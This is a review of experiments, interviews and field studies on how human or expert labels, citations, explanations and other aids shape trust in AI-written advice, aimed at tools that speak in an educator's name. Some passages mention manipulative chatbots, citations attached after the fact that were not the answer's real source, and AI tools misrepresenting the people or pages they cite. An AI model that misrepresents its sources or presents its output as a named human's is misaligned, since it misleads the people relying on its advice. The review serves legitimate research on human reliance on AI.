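To narrow this down, Jacobsen and colleagues looked only at the 85 trainees who had received AI feedback. Those who thought it came from a peer rated it 1.22 points more useful than those who recognised it as AI. Those who thought it came from an expert rated it 1.00 point more useful, but this difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.085). The ratings of these two mistaken groups didn't differ significantly from each other. Any benefit therefore seems to have come from believing that a human wrote the feedback, and there was no sign that believing the human was an expert added to it. But only 23 trainees mistook the AI for an expert, so the study could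 easily have missed an added benefit.

The researchers point out that differences between human and AI writing can't explain this result, because an AI wrote all of these messages. But a trainee who liked her message could still have been more inclined to think a human wrote it.

Trainees adopted 52% of the AI's suggestions, 45% of the experts' and 42% of the peers'. They were more likely to adopt higher-quality feedback. Once the researchers accounted for quality, neither the feedback's true source nor whether trainees had guessed it correctly significantly predicted adoption.

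This is only weak evidence that beliefs about the source affect ratings but not behaviour, because the researchers had told trainees to implement the suggestions in the feedback instead of their own ideas. Even trainees who distrusted the AI were supposed to follow its suggestions, so distrust had little chance to affect uptake. The analysis of uptake also included only 160 people.

### Learners' ratings and revisions

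Randomly assigning labels to learners can show whether the label itself changes anything. *Human-Labeled Feedback Signals More Investment* gave 282 American college students the same feedback, credited to either an AI or a human instructor. Students found it more useful, more relevant to them and easier to act on when it was credited to the instructor. They also thought more effort had gone into it. This belief statistically explained the differences in usefulness and ease of action, while their views of AI's competence did not. But the label did not significantly affect how much they engaged with revising their work.

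A smaller experiment found that an AI label could even increase revision. In *Students’ psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback*, 52 advanced learners of Chinese received identical AI feedback on an essay. Those who thought it came from an experienced teacher rated it slightly but not significantly higher, while those who thought it came from an AI made more changes to the text (*p* = 0.017). The study suggests that the latter group felt less judged and freer to experiment. The experiment is too small to be conclusive, and more changes don't necessarily make a better essay.

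Other work also gives little reason to expect that labelling feedback as human will make learners use it more. Jacobsen and colleagues cite a study by Kao and Reynolds in which language learners wrote better when they believed their feedback came from an automated system rather than a teacher. Well before modern chatbots, Lipnevich and Smith found that detailed feedback improved college students' essays whether it supposedly came from an instructor or a computer.

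Revealing the source changes ratings of feedback people have already seen. Glessmer (2025) describes an experiment by Nazaretsky and others in which students evaluated teacher and AI feedback, first without knowing which was which and then knowing. At first, most students credited the better feedback to the teacher. Once they knew the sources, they rated the teacher's feedback higher than before and the AI's lower.

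According to Jacobsen and colleagues, Zhang and others found that learners rated AI feedback lower when they knew where it came from, but gave their highest ratings to feedback that a human and an AI had produced together. Reis and colleagues, by contrast, found that the public rated medical advice from a doctor and an AI no higher than advice from an AI alone. How the partnership was described could explain the difference, since Reis and colleagues' second study presented the doctor as revising a chatbot's answers. Learners may also imagine that a teacher read their work and used AI to help write the comments, and most experts who put their names on a product could not be that involved.

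### When learners don't believe a human is there

Labelling feedback as human can only motivate people who believe the label. *Same Feedback, Different Source* (Morris and Maes, 2026) gives the clearest indication of what might happen when they don't.

Researchers recruited 150 adults online for a tutorial on creating pictures with code, and analysed the results of the 148 who submitted any code. At four points, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4 gave each participant feedback on their own program. Some participants received it after 5 seconds with an AI label, and others received it after 60 seconds with the same label. The rest also waited 60 seconds, but the researchers told them that the feedback came from a human teaching assistant. Including the delayed AI feedback allowed the researchers to separate the effect of the label from the effect of waiting. Participants who waited longer for AI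 feedback wrote more complex programs.

Of the 50 participants whose feedback supposedly came from a teaching assistant, 23 (46%) said afterwards that they hadn't believed this. The other 27, who believed it or were unsure, spent an average of 948 seconds on the task, 28% longer than the 741 seconds spent by participants who had waited equally long for AI feedback. The *p*-value was 0.013, just above the stricter threshold of 0.01 that the researchers had set in advance because they were testing five outcomes. These 27 participants did not rate the feedback as significantly more helpful, so their behaviour may have changed even though their ratings didn't.

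The disbelievers wrote shorter and simpler programs and spent less time on the task than participants who had waited equally long for openly labelled AI feedback. About 26% of the disbelievers said they had skimmed the feedback, compared with 7% to 10% in the other groups. They also reported less interest in the tutorial. Morris and Maes suggest that a false claim of human involvement can undermine motivation because the relationship feels inauthentic, whereas an AI label makes no such claim.

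This backfire effect is plausible, but the comparison behind it is exploratory. The researchers randomly assigned the label but not whether participants believed it, and they asked about belief only after the tutorial. Somebody who found the tutorial boring might have skimmed the feedback, written little code and then decided that the assistant was fake. Believers and disbelievers started with similar coding experience and opinions of AI, but they may not have been equally diligent.

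The finding about extra effort has a related weakness, because the analysis excludes people who did not believe their feedback came from a teaching assistant but keeps everyone whose feedback was openly labelled as AI. If less diligent people are more likely to disbelieve the teaching assistant label, excluding them would make the label appear to increase effort even if it had no effect.

A rough calculation that adds the disbelievers back in supports this concern. Compared with participants who waited equally long for AI feedback, believers spent 0.61 standard deviations more time on the task and disbelievers spent 0.70 less. Weighted by group size, these differences almost exactly cancel out, so claiming that a human was involved apparently had no effect on average time. The label may have encouraged some people and discouraged others, or it may have had no effect on anyone and diligent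 participants were more inclined to believe it. Researchers could test this by making the claim more believable for a randomly chosen group of participants, for example by introducing the assistant properly.

The share who disbelieved was higher than in Gallegos and colleagues' study, where only about 11% of participants doubted that a policy expert had written the message they read. But those participants read a single message, while Morris and Maes's participants received detailed comments on their own code four times, each after exactly a minute. A claim of human authorship would be even harder to believe if an AI tool gave personal advice instantly, many times a day.

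### Who loses trust after a mistake

Advice may also come from a human and an AI working together, and a mistake by one of them could affect trust in both. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, asked 157 people recruited online to play students choosing courses with a human adviser. In half the versions, the student chose an invalid course and the adviser failed to notice at first. The adviser then found the problem in a rule book, found it by asking an AI to check, or learned of it from an AI monitoring the conversation. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

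The adviser's mistakes lowered trust in the adviser on every measure, even though the final schedule was always right. Trust in the AI didn't rise significantly when it caught a mistake. Only two of the three ratings of the adviser and AI as a pair fell significantly.

Participants also said how likely they would be to use the adviser again, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| How the courses were checked | No mistake | Corrected mistake | Drop |
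|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser used a rule book | 6.36 | 4.39 | 1.97 |
| Adviser asked an AI | 6.10 | 4.89 | 1.21 |
| AI monitored automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | 0.61 |

The drop looked smaller when an AI was involved, but the differences between the drops were not statistically significant. The AI was right every time it intervened, so participants never learned how trustworthy it would be on a harder problem.

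In a later paper, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) applied the same design to medicine. They showed 166 members of the public a video of a technician scanning a patient's leg for a blood clot, and asked them to imagine being the patient. They then combined the results with those of the advising experiment, giving 323 participants in total. Mistakes lowered all eight ratings of the human expert. Among participants whose expert had AI support, mistakes had no significant effect on ratings of the AI or the pair. However, the researchers did not directly test whether the human's ratings fell more than the AI's.

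In the medical experiment, the AI's role affected how expert the technician seemed. Participants rated the technician's expertise at 5.71 out of 7 when an AI monitored the scan automatically, 4.99 when the technician asked the AI for help, and 4.61 when the technician used a reference book. The advising experiment found no such differences. Perhaps patients think less of a technician who has to stop and look something up, though the study didn't test this explanation.

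These results suggest that people hold the human responsible when a human and an AI work together, which should worry an expert who lends her name to an AI tool. But the human in these experiments had made the mistake, while the expert may never have seen the tool's wrong advice. Users who understand this might blame the company instead. To test this, researchers would have to let the AI make the mistakes and vary whether it carried an expert's name.

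Students' comments offer slight evidence of how people might react to mistakes in AI advice. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students reported five mistakes by tutors presented as human and five by tutors presented as AI. One student called an AI tutor's mistake "expected" and thought the tutor had forgotten the right answer. Another said "It's okay" after a tutor presented as human marked a correct answer wrong and then noticed the error. Both students were forgiving, but the first already expected little of the AI. A respected expert's name would raise expectations, which could make the same mistake more disappointing.

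Kim and colleagues' participants received advice from a professional, but professionals who use an AI tool have to decide whether to act on its advice. In *Educator use of algorithmic advice in decision making*, Milman (2026) studies educators in a position closer to this, using a virtual simulation of course recommendations.

### What carries over to practising teachers

The preference for a human source in ratings probably carries over to professionals, since Mertens and others found it among teachers too. Effects on behaviour are much less likely to, because following advice means different things for learners and professionals.

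Acting on feedback is usually extra work for a learner, who has to reread the essay, understand the comment and rewrite a paragraph. A label that motivates her should therefore increase both her effort and her uptake. For a practising teacher, accepting a suggestion is often easiest. The Greek teachers could leave the 5 alone without effort, but they had to check the answers to correct it. A label that motivates a teacher to work harder might make her follow wrong advice less often, while one that reassures her might increase uptake because she checks less.

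Learners and professionals also want different things from an adviser. The college students valued the human label largely because they thought somebody had put effort into their feedback. A teacher who asks an AI tool for a lesson plan knows that the educator named on it hasn't read anything about her class. She may still value the educator's expertise, but the experiments with learners give little evidence on whether she would. Jacobsen and colleagues' trainees didn't rate AI feedback significantly higher when they mistook it for an expert's than when they mistook it for a peer's.

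Practising teachers are also better able to judge the advice, because they can compare it with what has worked in their own classes. A trainee may not know whether a learning goal is well written, so she has more reason to consider who wrote the feedback. But experienced teachers don't always check advice thoroughly. The Greek teachers averaged about 20 years of experience and still left much of the error in place when the correct answers were in front of them.

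Of the learners' results, their disbelief may be the most relevant to named-expert tools. Students in a real course know their teaching assistant and can ask whether she wrote a comment, so they should believe the claim more readily than Morris and Maes's participants did. A famous educator's name on an instant answer is less believable. A teacher who reacts as the disbelieving learners did may skim the advice and miss something useful, but her suspicion could also lead her to check it more carefully, which would help when the advice was wrong.

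## Experiments on citations, explanations and other aids to judging advice

A teacher who suspects that a famous educator never saw her lesson plan needs a way to check the plan before she can act on that suspicion. To help users check advice, developers have added links to sources, explanations, or a step that makes users give their own answer before they see the AI's. Researchers have tested these aids mostly on the general public and without naming an expert, and several of them make people trust the advice more whether or not it is good.

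### Citations as reassurance

A citation, like a named expert, points to someone outside the machine who supposedly supports the advice, and the user can also open it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people recruited online ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to web pages about the answer, while others saw pages the software had found for someone else's questions.

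Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did. Random citations raised it less than relevant ones, and seemed not to raise it at all when participants checked them. Participants rated those answers 7.55 on average, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations. They checked a citation for only 193 of 1,976 answers (about 10%), and resting the mouse on a citation's number to reveal a web address was enough to count as checking.

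Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Ding and colleagues interpret this using the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them. On that reading, participants already doubted the answers before they checked the citations. The experiment can't rule out that checking caused the doubt, because participants chose which citations to look at.

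The software generated an answer, put it into a search engine and attached the top results as citations, so even the relevant citations were not the sources of the answers. A developer could do the same with an educator's books by having the model generate an answer without using them and then linking to the closest matching passage.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 US adults. They showed participants Google's AI-written answers to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines, and varied what surrounded the answers. Reference links increased people's trust and their willingness to share the answer, even when the links were invented or broken, and by just as much as valid links did. In separate analyses of each question, though, the links had a significant effect on only three of the nine.

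Some answers also carried a line stating what share of users had found them helpful. Participants trusted answers with high figures more, even though the researchers had drawn the figures at random, either from 65% to 95% or from 5% to 35%. These figures are perhaps the closest thing to an endorsement in any of these experiments. Highlighting passages where the AI's confidence was low reduced trust, even when the display also highlighted passages where its confidence was high.

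Neither experiment tells us about over-reliance, because neither compared right answers with wrong ones or asked participants to make a decision.

### When the cited answer is wrong

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. An AI called Theta answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, links to three web pages, both or neither.

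| Added to the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages participants' accuracy over the right and wrong answers. Without any aid, participants agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, because the researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong.

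Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, whereas sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points and increased agreement with right ones by six. The six-point increase was not significant on its own, but the difference between the two changes was. Sources therefore improved calibration here, although the best-performing condition still did only slightly better than chance.

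The web pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so this experiment shows how good sources can affect decisions, but not how links as bad as some of Li and Aral's would affect them.

Most of the 308 participants (189) never opened a source, while 45 opened one whenever they could. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they clicked, 24.2% if they ignored the links and 19.5% if there were no links. Careful people may click more, which would exaggerate the benefit of clicking. Even the 37.0% is discouraging, because people who opened a good source still went along with the wrong answer nearly two times in three.

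Sources also made participants more confident in their final answers, even when the AI was wrong. When the AI gave no explanation, confidence after a wrong answer averaged 5.43 out of 7 with sources and 4.92 without.

Explanations that contradicted themselves did help people notice errors. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were of this kind. In one, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. An explanation can therefore expose a mistake, but mainly when it is flawed itself, and a teacher who reads a fluent, consistent argument for a wrong lesson plan would not have that clue.

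### Putting the evidence on the page

If few people click on links, a developer could show the evidence itself. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested a fact-checking tool that did this. They showed 208 online workers eight claims, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, an AI gave a verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents opened on the same page. Participants decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

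All but three participants opened at least one document, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Participants used 73.4% of the AI's correct verdicts and 35.7% of its incorrect ones, a gap of about 38 percentage points. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the gap with sources alone was about five points.

The difference can't all be attributed to the display, because every participant in the fact-checking experiment had access to the evidence, leaving no comparison group without it. The questions also differed, and people could decline a verdict without supplying a better one. The researchers had also redesigned the task to focus attention on whether the AI was reliable, which a teacher with thirty lesson plans to write may not be thinking about.

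The experiment varied the explanations. One group read why the AI had reached its verdict, another read why it was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and the percentage. The shares of correct verdicts (71% to 76%) and incorrect verdicts (32% to 39%) that people used did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who got an explanation read less of the evidence. In those two groups, 55% to 57% of people opened every document, compared with 83% in the group without an explanation.

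Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources to avoid biasing participants. Participants complained, and some tried to judge a document's reliability from its format or language. Several took statistics as a sign of quality, even without knowing where the numbers came from. When people can't see who a source is, they seem to rely on other cues, which may be worse guides than a name.

He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think*, compared four ways of displaying sources. They asked 372 people to write a short essay on a policy question with help from a chatbot that cited web pages. The sources were hidden behind a button, popped up when the mouse passed over a number, appeared in a list below each answer, or sat in a sidebar next to the sentences they supported. The type of display had no significant effect on trust.

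The sidebar did affect the essays, which an AI model scored for critical thinking. As the number of citations rose, the sidebar group's scores improved relative to the hidden-source group's. With few citations, the sidebar seemed to lower scores. The published coefficients imply that the two groups would score equally at around 18 citations, and participants saw about 26 on average. A tool built on one educator's books would rarely cite that many passages, so it may not have this advantage. The researchers didn't score the chatbot's advice as right or wrong, and they didn't control how many citations each person saw.

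### Showing how the AI reached its answer

Many AI products now show the model's reasoning before its answer. This seems like it should help users judge the answer, especially users who know something the AI doesn't.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested that situation. They asked 752 people to play hiring managers and predict which candidates a company would hire. For each candidate, participants made a prediction, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final prediction, earning a small bonus for every correct one. In the first 20 rounds, both participants and the AI had the candidates' scores for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a score for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this score.

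| | No reasoning shown | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with AI, extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from extra information (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Participants sensibly followed the AI less when they had more information than it did. But those who saw its reasoning adjusted less, and their extra information improved their accuracy by two to three points less. Brief and extensive reasoning had about the same effect.

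The loss may be a little smaller than it looks. Showing the reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first 20 rounds, when following the AI was a good idea, so the group that saw it had less room to gain. The increase in agreement during the later rounds doesn't depend on that comparison, though, and was the larger of the two increases. Chen and colleagues don't separate agreement with right recommendations from agreement with wrong ones, so it isn't clear how much of the increase was over-reliance.

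Most teachers are in the same position as these participants in the later rounds. A teacher may know that half her class missed last week's lesson, while the tool has been told only that the topic is fractions. Telling Chen and colleagues' participants that the AI lacked the crucial fact did not fully protect them. But they were members of the public playing a role, and a teacher may hold more firmly to what she knows about children she sees every day.

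There is much less evidence from teachers. *The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers’ Trust and Acceptance* describes a study in which 41 practising chemistry teachers each saw several kinds of explanation for an AI tool's recommendations. They understood explanations based on chemistry, which might refer to a pupil's confusion about chemical bonds, better than explanations based on data, which might show which test answers most influenced the software. Teachers who understood the explanations better also tended to trust the tool more and accept more of its recommendations.

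This finding is useful to anyone designing a tool for specialists, and it suggests that teachers would welcome an explanation in an educator's own terms. It doesn't show that such an explanation would improve their decisions. The study measured understanding, trust and acceptance, and teachers could score highly on all three while accepting bad recommendations. Understanding and trust were also correlated in a small sample, which doesn't establish that one caused the other.

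*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, helps make sense of these mixed results. It summarises five earlier experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task from scratch. A worked solution to a maze or a sum can be that easy to check, but an argument for teaching fractions in a certain order usually isn't, because the teacher would have to try the lesson to find out whether the order works. Even easy checking isn't always enough, since the Greek teachers had the correct answers in front of them and still left many wrong marks in place.

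### Making people think first

A developer can also change when people see the advice instead of adding information to it. Cognitive forcing interrupts users so that they think before accepting a suggestion, typically by having them make their own decision first or by hiding the suggestion until they ask for it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

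*To Trust or to Think* (2021) applied cognitive forcing to AI advice and found that it reduced over-reliance significantly more than simply explaining the AI's recommendations did. However, people liked it less, and they tended to trust and prefer the systems they performed worse with. People with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, benefited disproportionately. Customers may therefore give the most useful version of a product the worst ratings, which would give companies little reason to sell it.

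Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing methods all failed, particularly among people with a low need for cognition, to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. In another experiment it cites, people saw only part of the AI's solution, presumably so that they would work out the rest. This reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with giving no explanation, but showing the complete solution reduced it more.

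Participants in the judge-advisor experiments described earlier also decide before seeing advice, so that the weight they give it can be measured. Deciding first is an aid that most commercial tools lack, so these experiments may underestimate how much people rely on bad advice at work. In the hiring experiment, for example, participants had to commit to a prediction before they saw anything from the AI, and its reasoning still swayed them.

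### When the AI declines to answer

An AI can also withhold advice when it has little to offer, which is known as AI abstention. Most research on this concerns when a system should abstain. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how abstention affects people's response to the advice they do get, in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*.

The researchers analysed data from 455 people recruited online, who each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. One group received advice every time. The other group read that the AI would give advice only when its input was likely to help, and then saw "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. The researchers had actually picked those two at random. They then measured how often each group switched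 to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

Among the roughly 30% who rated their own financial skills highest, acceptance was 38.2% when the AI had always advised and 53.3% when it had sometimes declined. Among everyone else, the figures were 73.4% and 68.1%. That drop was not significant, but the difference between the groups was.

Among confident participants, abstention did more to prevent a drop in acceptance of the AI's advice than to raise it. When their first answer was wrong, those who got constant advice accepted 56.7% of it early on and 41.4% later. Those whose AI sometimes withheld advice went from 60.6% to 67.2%. Participants' response to abstention depended on how expert they thought they were, and the accuracy of their first answers did not predict it.

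Wolczynski and colleagues think constant advice tires confident people because they have to weigh every recommendation against their own opinion. Confident participants did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes declined to give advice (2.14 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). But the researchers estimate that this reduction in effort raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, a small part of the 15-point difference. Irritation may also have contributed. Where one group got no advice, the other got two recommendations to pick a different, equally good option, which might annoy a confident person. The researchers looked for signs of this and found none, but they had only 115 confident participants.

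Because the AI's advice was always right, this experiment could test for under-reliance but not over-reliance. In an exploratory analysis, confident participants seemed to end up with more correct answers. Practising professionals might respond like the confident group, but the participants were members of the public who thought they were good with money.

### Rejecting good advice because someone is watching

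People can also reject good advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to sort images into categories, a real job similar to work they had done before. They answered, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. An evaluator then helped decide who would be invited back at double the pay.

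Freelancers who knew that the evaluator would see only their accuracy switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases and got 79.1% of the images right. Those who knew that the evaluator would also see how often they switched to the AI's answer switched in 26.2% of cases and got 76.4% right. This second group spent longer on their first answers without improving them, and became no better at choosing when to follow the AI.

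This happened even though everyone knew that the evaluator had been told to look for accuracy. Telling workers that the evaluator knew about their strong records didn't help either. Workers' choices about their public feedback suggested that they were afraid of seeming to lack confidence in their own judgement. Their fear was apparently justified, because returning workers whom Almog later asked to evaluate others penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer, although their pay depended only on choosing an accurate partner.

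This experiment is the closest to real work of all those on aids and obstacles to using advice. It identifies a cause of under-reliance that better explanations or citations would not remove. Professionals may not use an accurate tool in a staffroom where colleagues can see the screen.

### What to expect from a name with a link

None of these experiments tested a display that names an expert and links to her own text, so the following predictions are inferences.

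Such a display would probably raise ratings of trust, perhaps even if the linked passage had little to do with the advice. The effect of irrelevant citations and invented links suggests this, and a respected name gives people a further reason not to check the passage. Professionals who ask for sources may want to check them, but most of Kim and colleagues' participants never clicked on one. Suppose a tool misrepresents the educator in ten suggestions, and the linked passages would make every misrepresentation obvious. If teachers opened links as often as those participants did, about a quarter of the time, they would miss seven or eight of the ten.

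Printing the passage next to the suggestion should work better than linking to it. The passage should be short and address the exact point, because teachers are unlikely to check the suggestion if that takes longer than planning the lesson themselves. If the AI adds its own summary of the passage, some teachers will probably read the summary instead.

Even careful reading would tell a teacher only part of what she needs to know. The sources in Kim and colleagues' study helped because they contained independent, mostly accurate facts that could contradict the AI. A teacher can use an educator's own book to check whether the AI has misrepresented the educator, but not whether the educator is wrong, since the book will usually repeat the same mistake in more persuasive detail. Somebody else's research, or a passage from an educator who disagrees, would be a better test of the advice itself.

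An explanation in the educator's voice is riskier. It would combine subject-specific language, which the chemistry teachers found easier to understand, with visible reasoning, which led Chen and colleagues' participants to underuse what they knew. The risk is greatest for decisions that depend on the teacher's knowledge of her own pupils, where she has the advantage. Asking her to sketch her own plan first might help her use some of that knowledge, though probably not all of it, and the extra step might annoy her.

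A tool could also decline to give advice in the educator's name when she has written nothing on the subject. This would remove the suggestions most likely to misrepresent her. It might also keep confident, experienced teachers willing to listen, but it could put off new teachers who want help every time.

The most distinctive benefit of naming the expert could be social. A teacher who is embarrassed to tell her head of department that she followed a chatbot may be happy to say she followed a well-known educator. If so, the name would reduce under-reliance on good advice, but it would also give her a respectable excuse for not checking bad advice.

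## Interviews, surveys and field studies in workplaces

Some professionals say that another person's name makes AI advice safer to act on. A senior cybersecurity analyst told researchers that nobody wants to admit they blindly followed a machine, but that knowing a colleague had done something similar "distributes the risk". Interviews are a good way to learn about such reasons, as well as social downsides and unplanned uses. They can't show how much a name changes people's decisions, or whether it improves them, because people don't always know what influences them and an interviewer can't see what they would have done without the name. None of the studies in this section randomly varied who the advice supposedly came from.

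### A colleague's name beside the recommendation

The analyst took part in a study of social transparency, which means showing users of an AI system how other people have dealt with its recommendations. In *Expanding Explainability*, Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2021) developed the idea in workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies. The participants wanted to know who had done what with the AI's advice, when and why. Social transparency differs from naming the expert behind the advice because the named colleague didn't produce the advice and may have rejected it.

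The researchers then interviewed 29 people who used, designed or developed AI systems. Fewer than a third were salespeople, and most of the others worked in cybersecurity or healthcare. Each played a salesperson pricing software for a client. The AI recommended $100 and listed the factors behind that figure. Participants chose a price and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. The interviewer then showed them how many teammates had sold at the recommended price, and then the records of three colleagues. Each record gave the colleague's name, photo, job title, decision, result, date and comments. One of the three, a director called Jess, had sold below cost to keep a customer.

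After seeing the records, 26 of the 29 participants lowered their price. The average price fell from $110.70 to $73.80, and average confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3. Ehsan and colleagues suggest that the information made people more cautious. But most teammates in the scenario had rejected the AI's price, and the study had no comparison group and no correct price, so the change shows only that participants responded to what they read. Their prices also became much more alike, as the standard deviation fell from about $57 to $16. Participants may have all learned the same useful facts, or they may have all followed the director.

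Some participants used a colleague's name mainly to know whom to call to "find out the rest of the story". Others used the colleague's rank or experience to decide how much weight their choice deserved, and one said that knowing a senior analyst's choice could be "the difference maker". Several took the director's discount as permission to offer one themselves. Participants also described a "transitive trust", in which they would trust the AI more if colleagues they trusted had accepted its advice. But the records left one designer more confident in the decision and less trusting of the AI.

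When Ehsan and colleagues asked participants to rank the four kinds of information, with 1 as the most important, "what" averaged 1.90 and "why" 1.97. "Who" came well behind at 3.03, just ahead of "when" at 3.10. But the same participants kept mentioning the director when they explained their thinking, so they may have ranked the information by what they thought ought to influence them rather than by what did.

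Participants worried about going along with the majority, or copying somebody because that person was senior or a friend. A human resources manager thought such groupthink would be especially harmful in hiring. Some participants suggested showing only job titles, which would stop people from favouring their friends but would not stop them from deferring to rank. Most salespeople were happy for everything to be visible, while many participants from healthcare and government had concerns.

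The records could also affect the people who appear in them. The analyst who liked sharing the risk also warned that some employers would use the records for surveillance. Almog's freelancers took less AI advice when an evaluator could see how often they took it, so colleagues might change their decisions, or the reasons they give, once they know everyone can read the records.

Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, again recommend social transparency, this time for large language models whose inner workings users can't inspect. They write that the interview study found that social transparency helped people calibrate their trust in AI. That claim is stronger than the study can support. Participants said they had adjusted their trust, but nobody measured whether it then matched the AI's reliability, and the original paper presents its insights as "formative instead of evaluative".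 A proper test would include cases where the AI was right and the respected colleague was wrong.

### Checking a source and trusting a name

When professionals say they want to know where AI advice comes from, they often seem to mean that they want to check it. An expert's name can help them do that, but it can also convince them that they don't need to. For example, one salesperson might call the director to ask about a discount the AI attributed to her, while another might copy it because her name is on it.

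This was clearest in *SpheriCity* (Qayyum, Werner and colleagues, 2026), in which sustainability experts reviewed a chatbot that answers questions using 36 reports, totalling about 2,800 pages, on how cities manage materials and waste. Six experts each spent at least two hours rating its answers to 13 questions. They commented that they trusted answers that cited a particular report and page because they could verify the claims. Three experts who had helped design the evaluation said they preferred an incomplete answer they could verify to a fuller one with unsupported details.

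The reviewers also found mistakes, including answers that treated Florida as a city and one about Southeast Asia that mentioned Panama City. One expert noticed that the chatbot had used a report on Athens to answer questions about a group of cities that didn't include Athens, an error most readers would have missed. Qayyum and colleagues write that small errors like these quickly undermined the experts' confidence in the system. The software takes page numbers from the stored documents to make invented citations less likely, but the researchers acknowledge that the language model can still misrepresent what is on the page.

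The paper also says that experts found answers with citations "significantly more trustworthy" than answers without clear evidence. This is a summary of the experts' comments. The study didn't test the effect of citations, because it compared three ways of searching the reports rather than the same answers with and without citations. The experts had also agreed to scrutinise the answers, which may explain why they cared so much about sources. In one of the citation experiments, most participants never opened the sources.

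Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and Kowald (2026), in *What Do Humanities Scholars Need?*, heard similar demands from people who work with medieval charters. They ran five focus groups about software that might recommend documents from a digital archive, and analysed the comments of 18 participants who did research, some of them archivists. Participants wanted to know why the software had recommended a document and to verify the reason themselves. One put the reason first and would only "then go and check the authority". An archivist asked what use a recommendation was if they couldn't understand it.

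Authority still mattered to some of them. One participant thought that presenting documents by "provenance and authority" was the most reliable approach and needed no further explanation. For archivists, provenance means where the documents themselves came from. Another participant wanted a setting for "expert recommendations". Both could still check the material, by asking for an expert's selection and then examining every document in it.

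Some scholars wanted recommendations that challenged the direction of their research, which would be hard to get from a tool built on one expert's work.

The archive had no recommendation system, so participants reacted to mock-ups. They may check less than they expect to when they have a deadline. Both groups also work in fields where tracing a claim to its source is part of the job, so salespeople or teachers might ask for less. But an expert's name without a supporting reason or document would give these professionals very little of what they asked for.

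### AI versions of managers and lecturers

When an AI speaks as a particular person, it is harder to treat that person's name as only a starting point for checking the advice. For *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) held six workshops in which 13 managers and 10 workers wrote and then discussed short stories about imagined "manager clones", AI agents that copy a particular manager's way of communicating and making decisions.

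Participants expected a clone to start with what the researchers call "borrowed credibility". They thought workers who already trusted a manager would feel more comfortable with that manager's clone. One manager thought people would be more open with a clone than with a generic AI, because it would feel like talking to someone they knew. He also thought a clone would be less likely than a human assistant to distort the manager's message.

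Workers also expected this trust to fade. They worried that they wouldn't know whether a message came from the manager or the software. This problem is made worse by how hard it is to explain an AI colleague's surprising answer, a difficulty Andersson and Elmqvist describe. Some workers would feel insulted if a manager sent a clone to a one-to-one meeting. One said of a manager who did this, "Why would I respect you?" Giving an AI a real person's identity could therefore damage people's opinion of that person even if the AI gave good advice.

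It was unclear who would take the blame for a clone's mistakes. One manager imagined returning to work and being blamed for things the clone had said. A worker expected to be the one who "takes the fall" if she followed the clone's advice and it backfired. The cybersecurity analyst, by contrast, saw a colleague's name as a way to share the blame. The difference may be that the analyst's colleague would have made a real decision and would have to stand by it, whereas a manager could say the clone had got it wrong.

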